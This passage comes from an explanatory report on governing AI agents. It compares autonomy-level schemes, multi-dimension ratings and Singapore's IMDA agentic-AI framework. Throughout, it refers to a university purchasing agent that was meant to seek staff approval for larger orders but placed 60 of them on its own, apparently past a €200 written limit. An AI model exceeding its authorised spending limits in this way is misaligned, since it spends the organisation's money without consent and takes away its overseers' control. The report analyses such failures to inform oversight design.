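| 3 | Consultant | It plans the purchases and asks staff for their preferences |
| 4 | Approver | It prepares the orders and asks staff to approve the important ones |
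| 5 | Observer | It orders everything, and staff can only watch or switch it off |

They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A highly capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult someone before every step. They propose that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. The developer might have to renew the certificate if the agent got a new tool or working environment. Access to the university's purchasing account would probably have required a renewal in March, three months before anyone found the orders.

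Others have adopted this scheme to some extent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, uses the same five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks, repeats the point that capability tests alone don't measure autonomy.

Feng and colleagues suggest a test in which evaluators first let the agent work alone, then add more and more human help until it succeeds often enough. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. A careless agent that never asks for help, and fails without it, could therefore get a low autonomy rating even though it runs unsupervised in practice. Evaluators would also need to record whether the agent stops when it is supposed to.

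The university's finance office meant its agent to work at level 4, with staff approving larger orders, but for 60 orders it worked at level 5. An autonomy rule must therefore specify whether it applies to the intended level or the observed one, so it can't entirely replace the choice between intended use and behavior.

Autonomy alone is also a poor measure of how much damage an agent can do. An agent that only runs a calculator may be very autonomous and almost harmless. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much they can affect their surroundings), the complexity of their goals and the range of tasks they can do. It uses these to compare systems as different as a Go-playing program and a Waymo car. Four ratings describe an agent much better than one, but a regulator would still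 have to decide which combinations require oversight.

Singapore's framework is the most practical of these schemes. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Organizations then consider other factors, such as whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether its actions are reversible, and whether it handles sensitive information.

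Under this approach, the university would have reassessed the agent in March, because the account let it spend money and some orders can't be canceled. The finance office would also have seen that the €200 limit belonged in the account settings, where the agent could not exceed it, because IMDA recommends technical limits over written instructions where possible.

One of the framework's case studies illustrates how an organization could apply such factors. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of request to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed solution. The agent doesn't work on the remaining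 10%, which include security changes. The university could sort its purchases in the same way, from cheap, returnable supplies to expensive equipment.

The framework is only guidance, and organizations assess themselves. Human approval may also become a formality, because people tend to trust a system that has usually been right. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. For example, a reviewer who approves 500 orders in a row, each within two seconds, probably isn't reading them.

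Classifying the agent by its autonomy and permissions would also have missed the chemists' ranking, because the agent only had to read application files it could already open and a person still chose whom to hire. IMDA's list includes the field an agent works in, so a careful university would have noticed the new use, but that factor is very close to the EU's test of intended purpose.
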